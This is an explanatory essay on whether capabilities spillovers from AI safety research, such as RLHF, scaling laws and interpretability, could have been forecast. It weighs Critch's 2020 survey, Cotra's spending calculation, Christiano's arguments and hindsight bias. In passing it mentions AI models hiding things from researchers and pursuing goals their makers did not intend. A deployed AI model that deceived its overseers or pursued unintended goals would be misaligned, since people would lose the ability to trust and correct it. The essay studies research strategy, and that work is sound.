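# Could the effects of past AI safety research on AI capabilities have been forecast?

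## What a capabilities spillover is and what would count as forecasting one

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, accidents or pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Some of this research has also made AI systems more capable or easier to sell. A capabilities spillover is an increase in what AI systems can do, or in how fast people develop them, that comes from research meant to make them safer. Many writers call this a "capabilities externality", borrowing a word from economics. The best-known examples come from training on human preferences, studies of how performance grows with scale, and tools for looking inside models. Could anyone have forecast how those lines of work would affect capabilities, and could a funder do the same for the next one?

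The answer matters to researchers choosing what to work on and publish, and to funders choosing what to pay for. Many of them think very capable AI would be dangerous if it arrived before anyone knew how to control it. If they are right, a project that helps a little with control but makes such AI arrive much sooner could do more harm than good. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of the textbook the AI Safety Book, advises safety researchers to consider the capabilities externalities of their work, which is useful advice only if they can foresee them. If the externalities can't be foreseen, a funder who screens for them will turn down good projects more or less at random. People still disagree about the externalities of particular projects. In the discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researchers who propose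 the work argue that its externalities are small compared with its benefits.

### The three lines of research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main form of preference learning, which trains a system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their judgements, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF works because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not write a rule for producing one.

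A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. The error typically falls as a power of the computation, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same fraction, about 11 percent if the exponent is 0.05. Someone worried about safety can use the formula to guess how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and a company can use it to decide that a bigger model is worth the money.

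Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. A network is an enormous collection of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so researchers try to work out which patterns in it carry which information, often by altering a pattern and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Researchers hope to catch a model that is hiding something, but *Safety isn't safety without a social model* raises the worry that developers who understand their models better will also build them faster.

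### How safety research can raise capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines the externality narrowly, as the gain in general capabilities when research makes a model score better on a safety measure partly by making it more capable overall. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't call these gains bad in themselves, since a more capable model can avoid some accidents but can also do more damage.

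Their example is preference learning. They point out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model towards what users like can amount to making it smarter. This is the most direct route from safety research to capabilities, because the method itself makes models more capable.

But a method can speed up AI progress while barely changing a model's abilities, by making the model useful enough that people pay for it. The revenue and the investors it attracts then fund a larger model. For example, a model that does what its user intends is safer in one obvious sense, and it is also a better product. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* adds that an obedient coding assistant can help its user build an unsafe AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition would miss most of these effects, because a model can sell far better without scoring any higher on a test of reasoning.

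A third route is that other researchers get an idea from reading a safety paper, even if they never use its method. A researcher might see a diagram of what one part of a network does and think of a different design for that part, or see a fitted curve and decide to try a much larger training run.

These routes leave different evidence. A team can measure a gain in a model's ability before it publishes. Added investment appears later, in accounts and funding rounds, where it is hard to separate from investment made for other reasons. The spread of an idea may leave a citation or no record at all. A forecaster who looked only at test scores could therefore be right about ability and still miss a larger effect through money or ideas.

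### Gross effect and counterfactual contribution

Uptake is the use of a method or finding by people who build more capable AI. It is the easiest part of a spillover to see, and it gives the gross effect, which is how much their systems improved when they used the method. The counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. It often makes sense to measure this difference in time.

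In an invented example, a safety team publishes a training method in January 2020 that raises the share of customers' questions a chatbot answers correctly from 60 to 80 percent. Every large company adopts it. The gross effect is 20 percentage points for as long as anyone uses the method. But a product team elsewhere was working on much the same idea, and without the safety team's paper it would have been equally likely to develop the method 4 or 20 months later. The expected delay is (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 months, so the safety team's expected contribution is 20 points for about a year.

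Even this overstates the effect on the field as a whole. Getting one method a year earlier speeds up the field by less than a year, because progress also depends on chips, data and other people's discoveries, which arrive at their own pace. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, AI with general, human-like abilities would have been delayed by one to four weeks.

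Many arguments about spillovers confuse uptake with counterfactual contribution. One person points out that everybody uses the method, another replies that somebody would have invented it anyway, and both can be right. We can check a forecast of uptake against what happened, but we can only compare a forecast of counterfactual contribution with other estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the safety team had done something else.

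### What a forecast has to contain

An ex ante forecast is a prediction that somebody recorded before the outcome was known. Even a recorded prediction can be hard to evaluate. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined the track record of old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn little from them, in large part because of how they were worded. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000. A 1964 forecast that weather forecasts would become "reliable" at some time between 1972 and 1988 is harder to check, because it is unclear how accurate they would have to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell how confident they were in the predictions they got wrong.

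A testable forecast of a spillover needs a direction (whether the work will speed development up, slow it down or leave it unchanged), a route, a size, a date and a probability. "Work on human feedback could end up helping capabilities" gives only a direction, and almost any later outcome would fit it. An invented forecast dated 2017 might give a 30 percent chance that by the end of 2022 some company will earn more than $100 million a year from a text-writing system trained on human comparisons. That forecast could have failed, but it is easier to write now that the outcome is known.

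Real statements tend to fall between the two. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that modelling user preferences can have "predictable capabilities externalities". They stated the direction and the route and gave a reason, but they gave no size, date or probability. Their statement is partly an observation as well as a forecast, because developers were already training language models this way.

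These requirements are not unusual. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has long included an optional table for recording such forecasts in its internal grant write-ups. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how the investigator enters a probability, a claim and a date, and later marks the claim true or false.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade such predictions is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score for weather forecasts that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything but what they believed. For events that either happen or don't, the version now in common use is

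BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

Suppose five lines of safety research are under way and exactly one of them later produces a large spillover.

| Forecast | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for the line that spilled over, 30% for one other, 10% for the remaining three | (0.16 + 0.09 + 3 × 0.01) / 5 | 0.056 |
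| 20% for every line | (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 | 0.16 |
| 0% for every line | (1 + 4 × 0) / 5 | 0.20 |
| 50% for every line | (5 × 0.25) / 5 | 0.25 |
| 90% for every line | (0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 5 | 0.65 |

The forecaster in the bottom row warned about the research that mattered, but has by far the worst score because they also predicted large spillovers from four research lines that did not produce one. The forecaster who dismissed every risk did better than a coin-flipper. When spillovers are rare, a score below 0.25 is therefore little evidence of skill. The score to beat is that of a forecaster who gives every line the base rate, which is the share of comparable past projects that had the outcome (here, 20 percent).

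Brier's example illustrates the same point. He scored ten forecasts of rain, for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while answering 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. Both figures need halving to compare with the table, because his original formula counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately and so runs from 0 to 2. About half of Open Philanthropy's scored predictions had come true, so 0.25 was a fair benchmark for its average of 0.217.

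Brier scores mean little unless they cover many forecasts. GiveWell (2024), which recommends charities to donors, had 198 resolved forecasts out of the 660 it made about its grants between 2021 and 2023. Three famous cases of safety research are too few to score this way. But we can still apply the idea behind the score by asking anyone who says they foresaw a spillover what probability they gave it, and what else they gave the same probability.

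### Why later recollections count for less

If nobody wrote down a probability, we can ask people what they thought at the time, but their answers are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows it.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the original experiments in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave probabilities to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four endings were false. Among English-speaking students, those without an ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent on average, while those who read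 that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, students who read an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who read no ending, by 10.8 points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of students rated the relevance of that detail 4.28 on a seven-point scale when they were given no ending, and 5.78 when they believed the British had won.

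In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have without them. They mostly couldn't, and still gave the stated outcome a higher probability in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, though there was almost no difference for the British victory. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. In 14 of 16 comparisons, students who knew an ending credited those others with more foresight than students without one did. This experiment is the closest to the present problem, because anyone who now says that the researchers of 2017 must have seen what was coming is also guessing what other people foresaw while knowing the outcome.

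FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect, while two lower-profile attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed. But the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers on the bias, with evidence from medical diagnosis, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. The bias looks real in both imitative and independent studies, but 10.8 points is not a reliable correction for a given memory.

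People misremember their own forecasts too. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various outcomes were. Weeks or months later, they asked the same students to recall their answers. About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. On the fitted lines, students who had given an outcome a 50 percent chance remembered a figure in the low seventies if they thought it had happened, and just under 40 percent if they thought it had not. The bias for events believed to have happened also looked more common after three to six months (84 percent of students) than after two weeks (67 percent), although that difference is borderline. Recollections of early work on RLHF may be biased in the same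 way, since they reach back years.

So a statement dated before the outcome is better evidence than a later recollection, even an honest one. This holds whether the person remembers having warned everybody or remembers that the risk looked negligible. But a reader who knows the outcome will pick the prescient statements out of the archive, much as Fischhoff's students picked out the officers' caution. The count therefore also has to include warnings about research that turned out not to advance capabilities.

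There are three main answers to whether anyone could have forecast the spillovers. The first is that they were foreseeable and some people foresaw them. The second is that researchers foresaw them and reasonably judged them to be small. The third is that nobody could have picked out in advance the few findings that would matter.

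## The case that the spillovers were foreseeable and some people foresaw them

Someone trying to predict spillovers in 2017 or 2020 did not need to know which technical methods would work. They could ask who would want the results. A company that sells AI wants it to do what customers ask, to work reliably and to be easy for engineers to fix. It will use research that helps with any of these, whatever the researchers' motives were. The argument that people could have foreseen the spillovers starts from this observation and has four premises:

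1. Companies' reasons for using the research were visible in advance.
2. Some people wrote, before the spillovers happened, that companies would use it.
3. Their warnings picked out the research that went on to spill over, and mostly left the rest alone.
4. The warnings were definite enough for a funder or a researcher to act on.

There is good evidence that the incentives were visible and that some people gave written warnings. The evidence that they warned about the right research is weaker, and the evidence that anyone could have acted on the warnings is weakest.

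### Critch's 2020 survey

The most important written warning is a survey of ten areas of AI research. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored each area on how much contributions to it would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad. He posted the survey on 19 November 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He also scored how neglected each area had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. By neglect he meant how far technical progress fell short of what he thought was needed. He called the scores "entirely subjective". These are five of the ten areas, with every score out of ten:

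| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form that can guide an AI | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems working when conditions change | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
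| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Making an AI's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Preference learning shares the lowest helpfulness score in the survey because Critch thought people would mostly use it to model consumers "just well enough to create products they want to use", or advertisements they would click on. That would bring AI products to market sooner and do little to prevent extinction. He extended the argument to alignment research, which tries to get an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. He wrote that progress in alignment speeds up the release of powerful systems and leaves society less time to establish treaties on their use.

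The warning covered RLHF. The survey's examples of preference learning include *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others that helped establish the method.

Critch also gave a rough date. A 2011 talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng had led him to conclude that deep learning would take off and create a need for safety work, though other researchers thought it was too soon to consider this. He now had a similar worry about preference learning and alignment "taking off in the 2020's and 2030's". A forecast that covers twenty years is easy to get right, but he was not repeating what most safety researchers already believed, since he described his view as unpopular and apologised to anyone it offended.

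Interpretability got the joint highest score for helpfulness, yet Critch predicted a spillover from it too. He expected companies to speed up their own development over the coming decade by making systems easier for their developers to understand. He thought interpretability would become "a crucial bottleneck" in product development for many companies. That decade runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

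Critch recommended interpretability research anyway, partly for a political reason. A company finds it harder to call a rule unworkable once researchers have published a way to comply with it, and he thought interpretability would make rules for AI easier to demand and meet. A funder who rejected all research with foreseeable spillovers would therefore have rejected one of the two areas Critch rated most helpful.

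### What the replies disputed

Several researchers replied to Critch's survey. In the main replies, they argued that preference learning had larger safety benefits than Critch thought, and none of them claimed that companies would have no use for it.

In his discussion of robustness, Critch assumed that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough. Research that improves reliability would then bring the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano suggested that companies instead weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed, and release when the total is high enough. In that case, the research would make the released system more reliable but slower than it would otherwise have been.

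In an invented example, a system scores 50 points for reliability and 20 for speed, and ordinary progress adds 10 points a year to each. Safety researchers then find a method that adds 20 points of reliability at once.

| The company releases when | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 90 | After 4 years, reliability 90 | After 2 years, reliability 90 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 150 | After 4 years, reliability 90 | After 3 years, reliability 100 |

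The method leads to an earlier release under both rules. In Christiano's version, the spillover is still there, but it is smaller and there is an added benefit. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he was happy to treat it as the only factor.

He added that he was not telling people to be afraid of robustness research because it "shortens timelines". He meant only that it did little directly for humanity's long-term future. The survey is therefore a weaker warning than it looks in hindsight. His remark about treaties does describe a harm, but a reader could have agreed with most of what he wrote about preference learning and thought the research a poor use of a safety researcher's time without thinking it dangerous.

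Christiano also gave the standard argument for alignment research, which is that AI systems may competently pursue things nobody wants, and that developers can reduce that risk by better controlling what their systems are trying to do. He suspected that most of the disagreement came from different estimates of the size of the various risks, and said that an argument about their relative size would do the most to change his mind. The two did not exchange such estimates.

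Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, argued that preference learning was useful even for Critch's own purposes. For example, if the public demanded that chatbots never trick people into thinking they are human, someone would have to turn that demand into a training signal, and could do so using people's judgements about which behaviour is acceptable. Shah also thought that companies had strong commercial incentives to make AI do what its users want. Largely for that reason, he put the risk of an existential disaster from AI trying to do something else at only 10 percent, even if nobody concerned about the long-term future intervened.

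Another commenter, Nisan, had less faith in the market and expected companies to stop at alignment good enough to pass an internal product review and avoid immediate lawsuits. Nisan did not think this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

These replies support the premise about incentives, because even people who disagreed with Critch about the value of preference learning did not dispute that there was a market for it.

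### Warnings that came after the first results

Critch predicted that preference learning would help companies sell AI. In a 2022 series of posts on what they called Pragmatic AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside predicted that it would make AI more capable. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, they reasoned that people prefer smarter models, so learning "task preferences" has "obvious externalities". A task preference is a judgement such as "I like this summary more", and people tend to like the more accurate and better organised summary. Companies had long collected similar judgements to improve translation, search and advertising.

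Their alternative was to teach models about things people value for their own sake, such as wellbeing, knowledge and friendship, and about principles such as impartiality. They expected these values to improve performance on ordinary tasks less than task preferences would, and to hold up better if the world changed a great deal.

The reasoning is good, but it came late. Hendrycks and Woodside began the series in May 2022. In March, OpenAI had published its paper on InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF, and reported that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The externality may well have been obvious by then, but that is little evidence about whether it was obvious in 2017.

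They were two of the clearest writers on spillovers, but they focused on how safety research could make systems more able and played down its commercial effects. Systems that look safe are more likely to reach the market, they wrote, but this is "a very small effect" compared with working on capabilities directly. ChatGPT became a huge commercial success later that year, although people still dispute how much of that RLHF explains.

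In January 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had spent two years telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He said the main disagreement about whether RLHF research was good or bad had been over whether this was true.

Habryka wrote this about two months after ChatGPT was released. He acknowledged that he might be misremembering the details of what others had said, and suggested checking old comments, since some of the arguments had taken place online. His account may well be accurate, but it is a recollection, so hindsight bias could have affected it.

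In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, Habryka criticised WebGPT in the comments on Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and clicking on links. Hilton, who had led the project, said he wanted to make models more truthful and to explore ways of supervising AI. Habryka called it some of the most "timelines-reducing" work he had seen, meaning that it would make very capable AI arrive sooner. He thought it "could very drastically increase economical returns from AI", and guessed that it would mainly draw more people into the same kind of research.

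Habryka estimated that OpenAI's average researcher did about ten times as much to bring such AI closer as one at another leading company, such as DeepMind, and probably a hundred times as much as one at most AI research organisations. When Christiano suggested that WebGPT accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the risk from OpenAI's activities, Habryka answered that 1 percent was a more reasonable starting point, because the project took up 4 or 5 percent of the research staff.

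This is a warning from Habryka, with a date on record, about the commercial effects of safety-motivated research, but it concerns WebGPT. In the same thread, he complained that some RLHF work had pushed the field towards systems that are harder to align, though he thought RLHF had a better case for an offsetting benefit. The more specific claim, that he had told people RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, rests on his recollection.

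### Which research the warnings picked out

Critch's warning about preference learning is less impressive if he also warned about everything else. His survey covers ten areas, so we can see what else he expected companies to exploit. He gave robustness a low score for much the same reason as preference learning, namely that companies need it to release products and will pay for it themselves. He expected multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly to help companies deploy fleets of machines that interact uncomfortably fast. Counting interpretability, he predicted substantial commercial use in at least four of the ten areas.

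Preference learning and interpretability are now among the best-known examples of spillovers, but robustness and multi-agent reinforcement learning are not. That is a respectable result, but anyone relying on the helpfulness scores would have worried as much about robustness as about preference learning.

The ranking is different if we use the neglect scores. Critch thought preference learning had already fallen from 5 to 1 by 2020, so it could fall only one more point. He expected the biggest drops between 2020 and 2030 in interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning, at four points each, and no drop of more than two points in any other area in the survey. Anyone who used the scores to guess where progress would be fastest after 2020 would have picked those two areas over preference learning.

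The survey also has no entry for scaling laws, although OpenAI researchers had published a major paper on them in January 2020. So even the broadest of these forecasts omitted one of the three famous cases.

Others took precautions without singling out a line of research. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its work on agent foundations, announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because those results might help people build more capable AI. In 2020 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked her colleagues to agree on guidelines for which results to publish, since safety research would sometimes turn up ways to improve capabilities.

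Critch was less worried about leaks, at least for agent foundations. He acknowledged that others could misuse such work, but pointed out that fundamental theory is hard to communicate even when you are trying to. Hendrycks and Woodside thought people could take caution about leaks too far. They argued that the same logic would rule out discussing the dangers of AI at all, because the discussion draws attention and investment to AI.

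MIRI's policy and Kosoy's request are good evidence that safety researchers took spillovers seriously years before ChatGPT. But a policy of keeping nearly everything private resembles a forecast that gives every project the same probability, and it would not have helped researchers choose between RLHF and interpretability. It is also hard to test, because outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results would have helped anyone build more capable AI.

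### Whether a funder could have acted on them

In December 2020, a funder considering a grant to train language models with RLHF could have read in Critch's survey that AI would reach the market sooner, because companies would make products that people want to use. The survey gave no probability and no estimate of how much sooner.

The scores cannot fill the gap, because a low helpfulness score might mean that an area has little effect of any kind or that its large benefits and large harms roughly cancel. Raemon, who later reviewed the survey on the forum, noticed this ambiguity after finding that the modest score for agent foundations concealed a mixture of benefits and harms. The funder would have wanted to know which explanation applied to preference learning, because a grant that does harm is worse than one that only wastes money.

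Critch was confident that preference learning would not be neglected, because advertisers had always needed it. If something replaced reinforcement learning, he wrote, preference learning for the new method would soon follow. But the more certain it is that companies will develop a method themselves, the less difference a safety team makes by developing it first. The incentives that make uptake easy to predict therefore also suggest that the team's counterfactual contribution, which the funder needs to know, is small.

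The same difficulty affects Habryka's warning about WebGPT. A commenter pointed out that Facebook had published a language model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT. Someone replied that Facebook's system was much more limited, since it added search results to the user's question and could not click on links. Both points matter for estimating how much WebGPT itself contributed, but Habryka's prediction about economic returns could be right either way.

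Blaming safety researchers for a large, foreseeable spillover requires believing that outsiders could see the value of something before companies did. That is possible. Habryka says that he saw it and most of the people he argued with did not. He recalls Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that if a lack of RLHF were really holding back sales, more people who cared mainly about capabilities would already have been working on it.

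## The case that the spillovers were foreseen and reasonably judged to be small

Long before ChatGPT, Paul Christiano considered whether his work would speed up AI. Open Philanthropy's notes of a 2015 conversation with him record his view that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. He thought other considerations offset this, such as the chance that AI would help with other threats to human survival, and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. He also thought a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of the work it paid for sped up AI.

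In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, someone asked Christiano to imagine that, a century later, his research had clearly been bad for the world, and to explain what had happened. He gave five possible explanations, in roughly descending order of plausibility. The last was that his "alignment" work had significantly hastened dangerous AI, either because developers needed the techniques to build anything important or because the techniques let them profit from what they built. He thought it more plausible that he would crowd out better researchers or persuade people of things that were false.

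So he had described the commercial route on the record and ranked it last. Many of his colleagues seem to have had a similar attitude. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a later survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 percent of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. But "some probability" could mean 1 percent or 90 percent, so the survey is weak evidence of how large they thought the effect was, and we need to look at the arguments instead.

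### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was writing in a personal capacity, made the most explicit calculation in 2021. She wanted more researchers to find ways to draw out knowledge that language models already had and some of their users lacked. For example, GPT-3's training text included a great deal about illness, but when asked for medical advice, it tended to imitate a random person on the internet. She expected most such projects to need RLHF. She also raised the obvious objection that impressive results might inspire people to invest heavily in larger models, and that this might do more harm than the research did good.

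She began her answer by noting that the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about 100 times what it spent on the kind of alignment work she had in mind. Suppose the figures were $30 billion and $300 million. A funder who adds $3 million to the alignment work increases it by 1 percent. To increase AI spending by 1 percent as well, that $3 million would have to attract $300 million, or $100 for every dollar. If it attracted $5 for every dollar, AI spending would rise by $15 million, or 0.05 percent.

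Cotra thought that $100 per dollar was possible but unlikely, because that much leverage is hard to get even when trying. Investors were already excited about AI, and companies were working hard to excite them further. Researchers motivated by safety would partly displace people who would have done similar work for profit, and could be careful about how they described their results. She also wasn't fully convinced that speeding up AI would be bad overall.

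The arithmetic is correct, but the $100 threshold holds only if a 1 percent increase in AI spending does exactly as much harm as a 1 percent increase in alignment work does good. If the harm is *w* times the good, the threshold is $100/*w*. Someone who sets *w* at 10 should worry about any project that attracts more than $10 of AI spending per dollar. The threshold is close to zero for someone who thinks this kind of alignment work is nearly useless, so they should worry about almost any project that attracts AI spending.

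The threshold also depends on what counts as AI spending. Cotra noted that much of the commercial money went into narrow applications such as self-driving cars. A commenter on her proposal, crediting Justin Shovelain, warned that alignment researchers' work might be closer to general, human-like AI than ordinary commercial or academic research. If only $3 billion of the $30 billion was bringing such AI closer, the threshold would be $10 even with *w* set at 1.

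The average effect can also depend on a single project. Suppose the $300 million pays for 100 projects of $3 million each, and 99 of them attract no investment while one attracts $30 billion. The average is $100 per dollar, exactly Cotra's threshold, but someone who examined a project at random would almost certainly find no effect. Habryka later argued that the effects of AI products tend to be heavy-tailed in this way. Cotra's remark that leverage is hard to get is convincing for a typical project, but it doesn't rule out a 1 percent chance of an enormous effect, which could make up most of the expected effect.

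Cotra conceded that exciting demonstrations were much more likely than written arguments to spur investment, and that her proposed research could produce them. This made her somewhat less enthusiastic, largely out of deference to people who worried more than she did. It probably should have reduced her enthusiasm further, because the demonstrations were part of the plan. She wanted results that felt "impressive and valuable" and could become products with some design and engineering work, and she counted impressing other machine learning researchers as an advantage.

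On the other hand, she deliberately asked for projects that a company would find inefficient, and making a model larger didn't count. One of her suggestions was to train a coding model using feedback from people who can't code and see whether it could match a model trained by expert engineers, even though a company that just wanted a good coding model would hire the engineers.

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, in work led by Christiano, used human feedback to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. Cotra guessed it was "reasonably likely" that without Christiano nobody would have published a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so.

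She offered this as evidence that the area was neglected and that more people could do some good there. But if the method helped companies sell AI, the same year would count towards the spillover. The year's gap also weakens her point about displacement, since safety researchers can't have been displacing much commercial work if no comparable paper was due for a year. Still, publishing one paper a year earlier speeds up AI as a whole by far less than a year. After ChatGPT, Christiano and Habryka's estimates of how much Christiano's early work or ChatGPT's release had sped up the whole field ranged from a few days to 16 weeks.

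Cotra's judgement about a $3 million project would have been wrong if the project had brought in more than $300 million of AI investment that would not have been made otherwise. Nobody can directly observe what investors would have done without the project, but a funder in 2021 could have got some evidence by showing investors a model before and after training on human feedback and asking how much they would invest in each.

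### A small share of the field

Christiano's argument in 2021 was more about people than money. He said he would be a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he spent all his time on it, and he wasn't trying to advance it. He was a much larger part of the safety work that would suffer if AI arrived sooner. He suspected that people who worried about large accidental harms were making "a huge quantitative error", because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort. He was more sympathetic to such worries in biosecurity, where it seemed easier to make things worse than better.

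In early 2023 he made a rough estimate that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about their effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He reasoned that even 10 percent more people working directly on capabilities would probably add only about 3 percent, because progress depends heavily on computing power and each additional researcher contributes less than the last. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

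A later forum comment in the same spirit turned the argument into a formula:

cost of the spillover / benefit of the safety work = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which the commenter put at 1 to 10 percent. B is how much those safety researchers speed up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10 percent for B and 10 for C. Multiplying the three gives a harm of 1 to 10 percent of the benefit.

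| Value of B | Cost if A is 1 percent | Cost if A is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of the benefit | 10% of the benefit |
| 1 | 10% of the benefit | equal to the benefit |
| 10 | equal to the benefit | 10 times the benefit |

The commenter thought B was the main point of disagreement, and that others in the safety community put it near 1, or near 10 for good alignment work. A B of 10 means that people who aren't trying to advance capabilities do so ten times as effectively as they would if they tried. This could happen if safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas that they would not have had while doing ordinary capabilities work.

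During the 2021 session, Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued that if safety researchers are broadly right about the dangers of AI, they are probably also right about some things in AI development that most of the field has got wrong. They might then contribute as much as a much larger group of ordinary researchers. She thought Christiano's overall point still stood, but that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else.

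When someone made a similar objection in 2023, Christiano answered that safety researchers' clever ideas had mostly been irrelevant to progress. He thought the field persistently overvalued clever ideas and undervalued spending money on larger models. If people concerned about safety had sped AI up, he thought, they had done so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially through OpenAI's training of GPT-3. The people involved had deliberately set out to make a big advance in capabilities, so he didn't regard the speedup as an accidental by-product of safety research. That distinction is fair, but the episode still fits Barnes's prediction quite well, because a small group noticed something that most of the field had undervalued and had a much larger effect than its size would suggest.

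*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, made two further objections. One was that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as too small to matter, the contributions would quickly add up. Christiano's figure of less than 1 percent already accounts for this, because it covers all safety researchers together.

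The other objection was that progress can look exponential for a while, so a small early push could compound into large consequences. Suppose capabilities double every year and a safety paper raises them by 5 percent today. After ten years, the gap between the two paths would be about 51 times the starting level. But the faster path would reach any given level only ln(1.05)/ln(2) = 0.07 years sooner, or about 26 days, and this lead would never grow. What matters for safety is when AI becomes dangerous, so compounding alone doesn't make the small push important. The push would matter much more if the paper also raised the rate of growth, for example by bringing in investors.

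Losing even 26 days might matter a lot if the safety work is hard to speed up. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, argued in *A note about differential technological development* that the bottleneck in alignment is serial work, which extra researchers can't speed up because each step has to wait for the one before. He thought that people who gave up time for more alignment work were mostly getting the sort that many people can do at once, and that this was nowhere near worth it. If he is right, C should be much higher than 10. The commenter with the formula disagreed, and complained that Soares had given no real evidence for the claim.

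One could test the small-share argument by listing the ten advances that did most for language models between 2017 and 2022. If safety researchers were a few percent of the field and much less effective than others at advancing capabilities, we should expect none of the ten to have come from research meant as safety work. Several such advances would refute the argument for that period. One might be luck, but it would still count against the argument if it mattered more than the other nine combined.

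### If it were valuable, companies would already be doing it

The efficiency argument, which Habryka remembers Christiano making before ChatGPT, is more specific to RLHF. Few capabilities researchers were working on the method, so a lack of it probably wasn't holding back sales. The argument assumes that if RLHF could have increased sales much, more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it.

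In his reply to Habryka, Christiano gave a slightly different account of his position, past and present. He had always thought that somebody would develop RLHF sooner or later, and his team had done it before it was a big deal commercially. This leaves open how valuable RLHF would become. Cotra's view in 2021 was closer to the version Habryka remembers. She wrote that she doubted profit-seekers were doing much work on human feedback, because "it doesn't seem that profitable yet". A few months earlier, Critch had written that he expected companies to want preference learning for their products.

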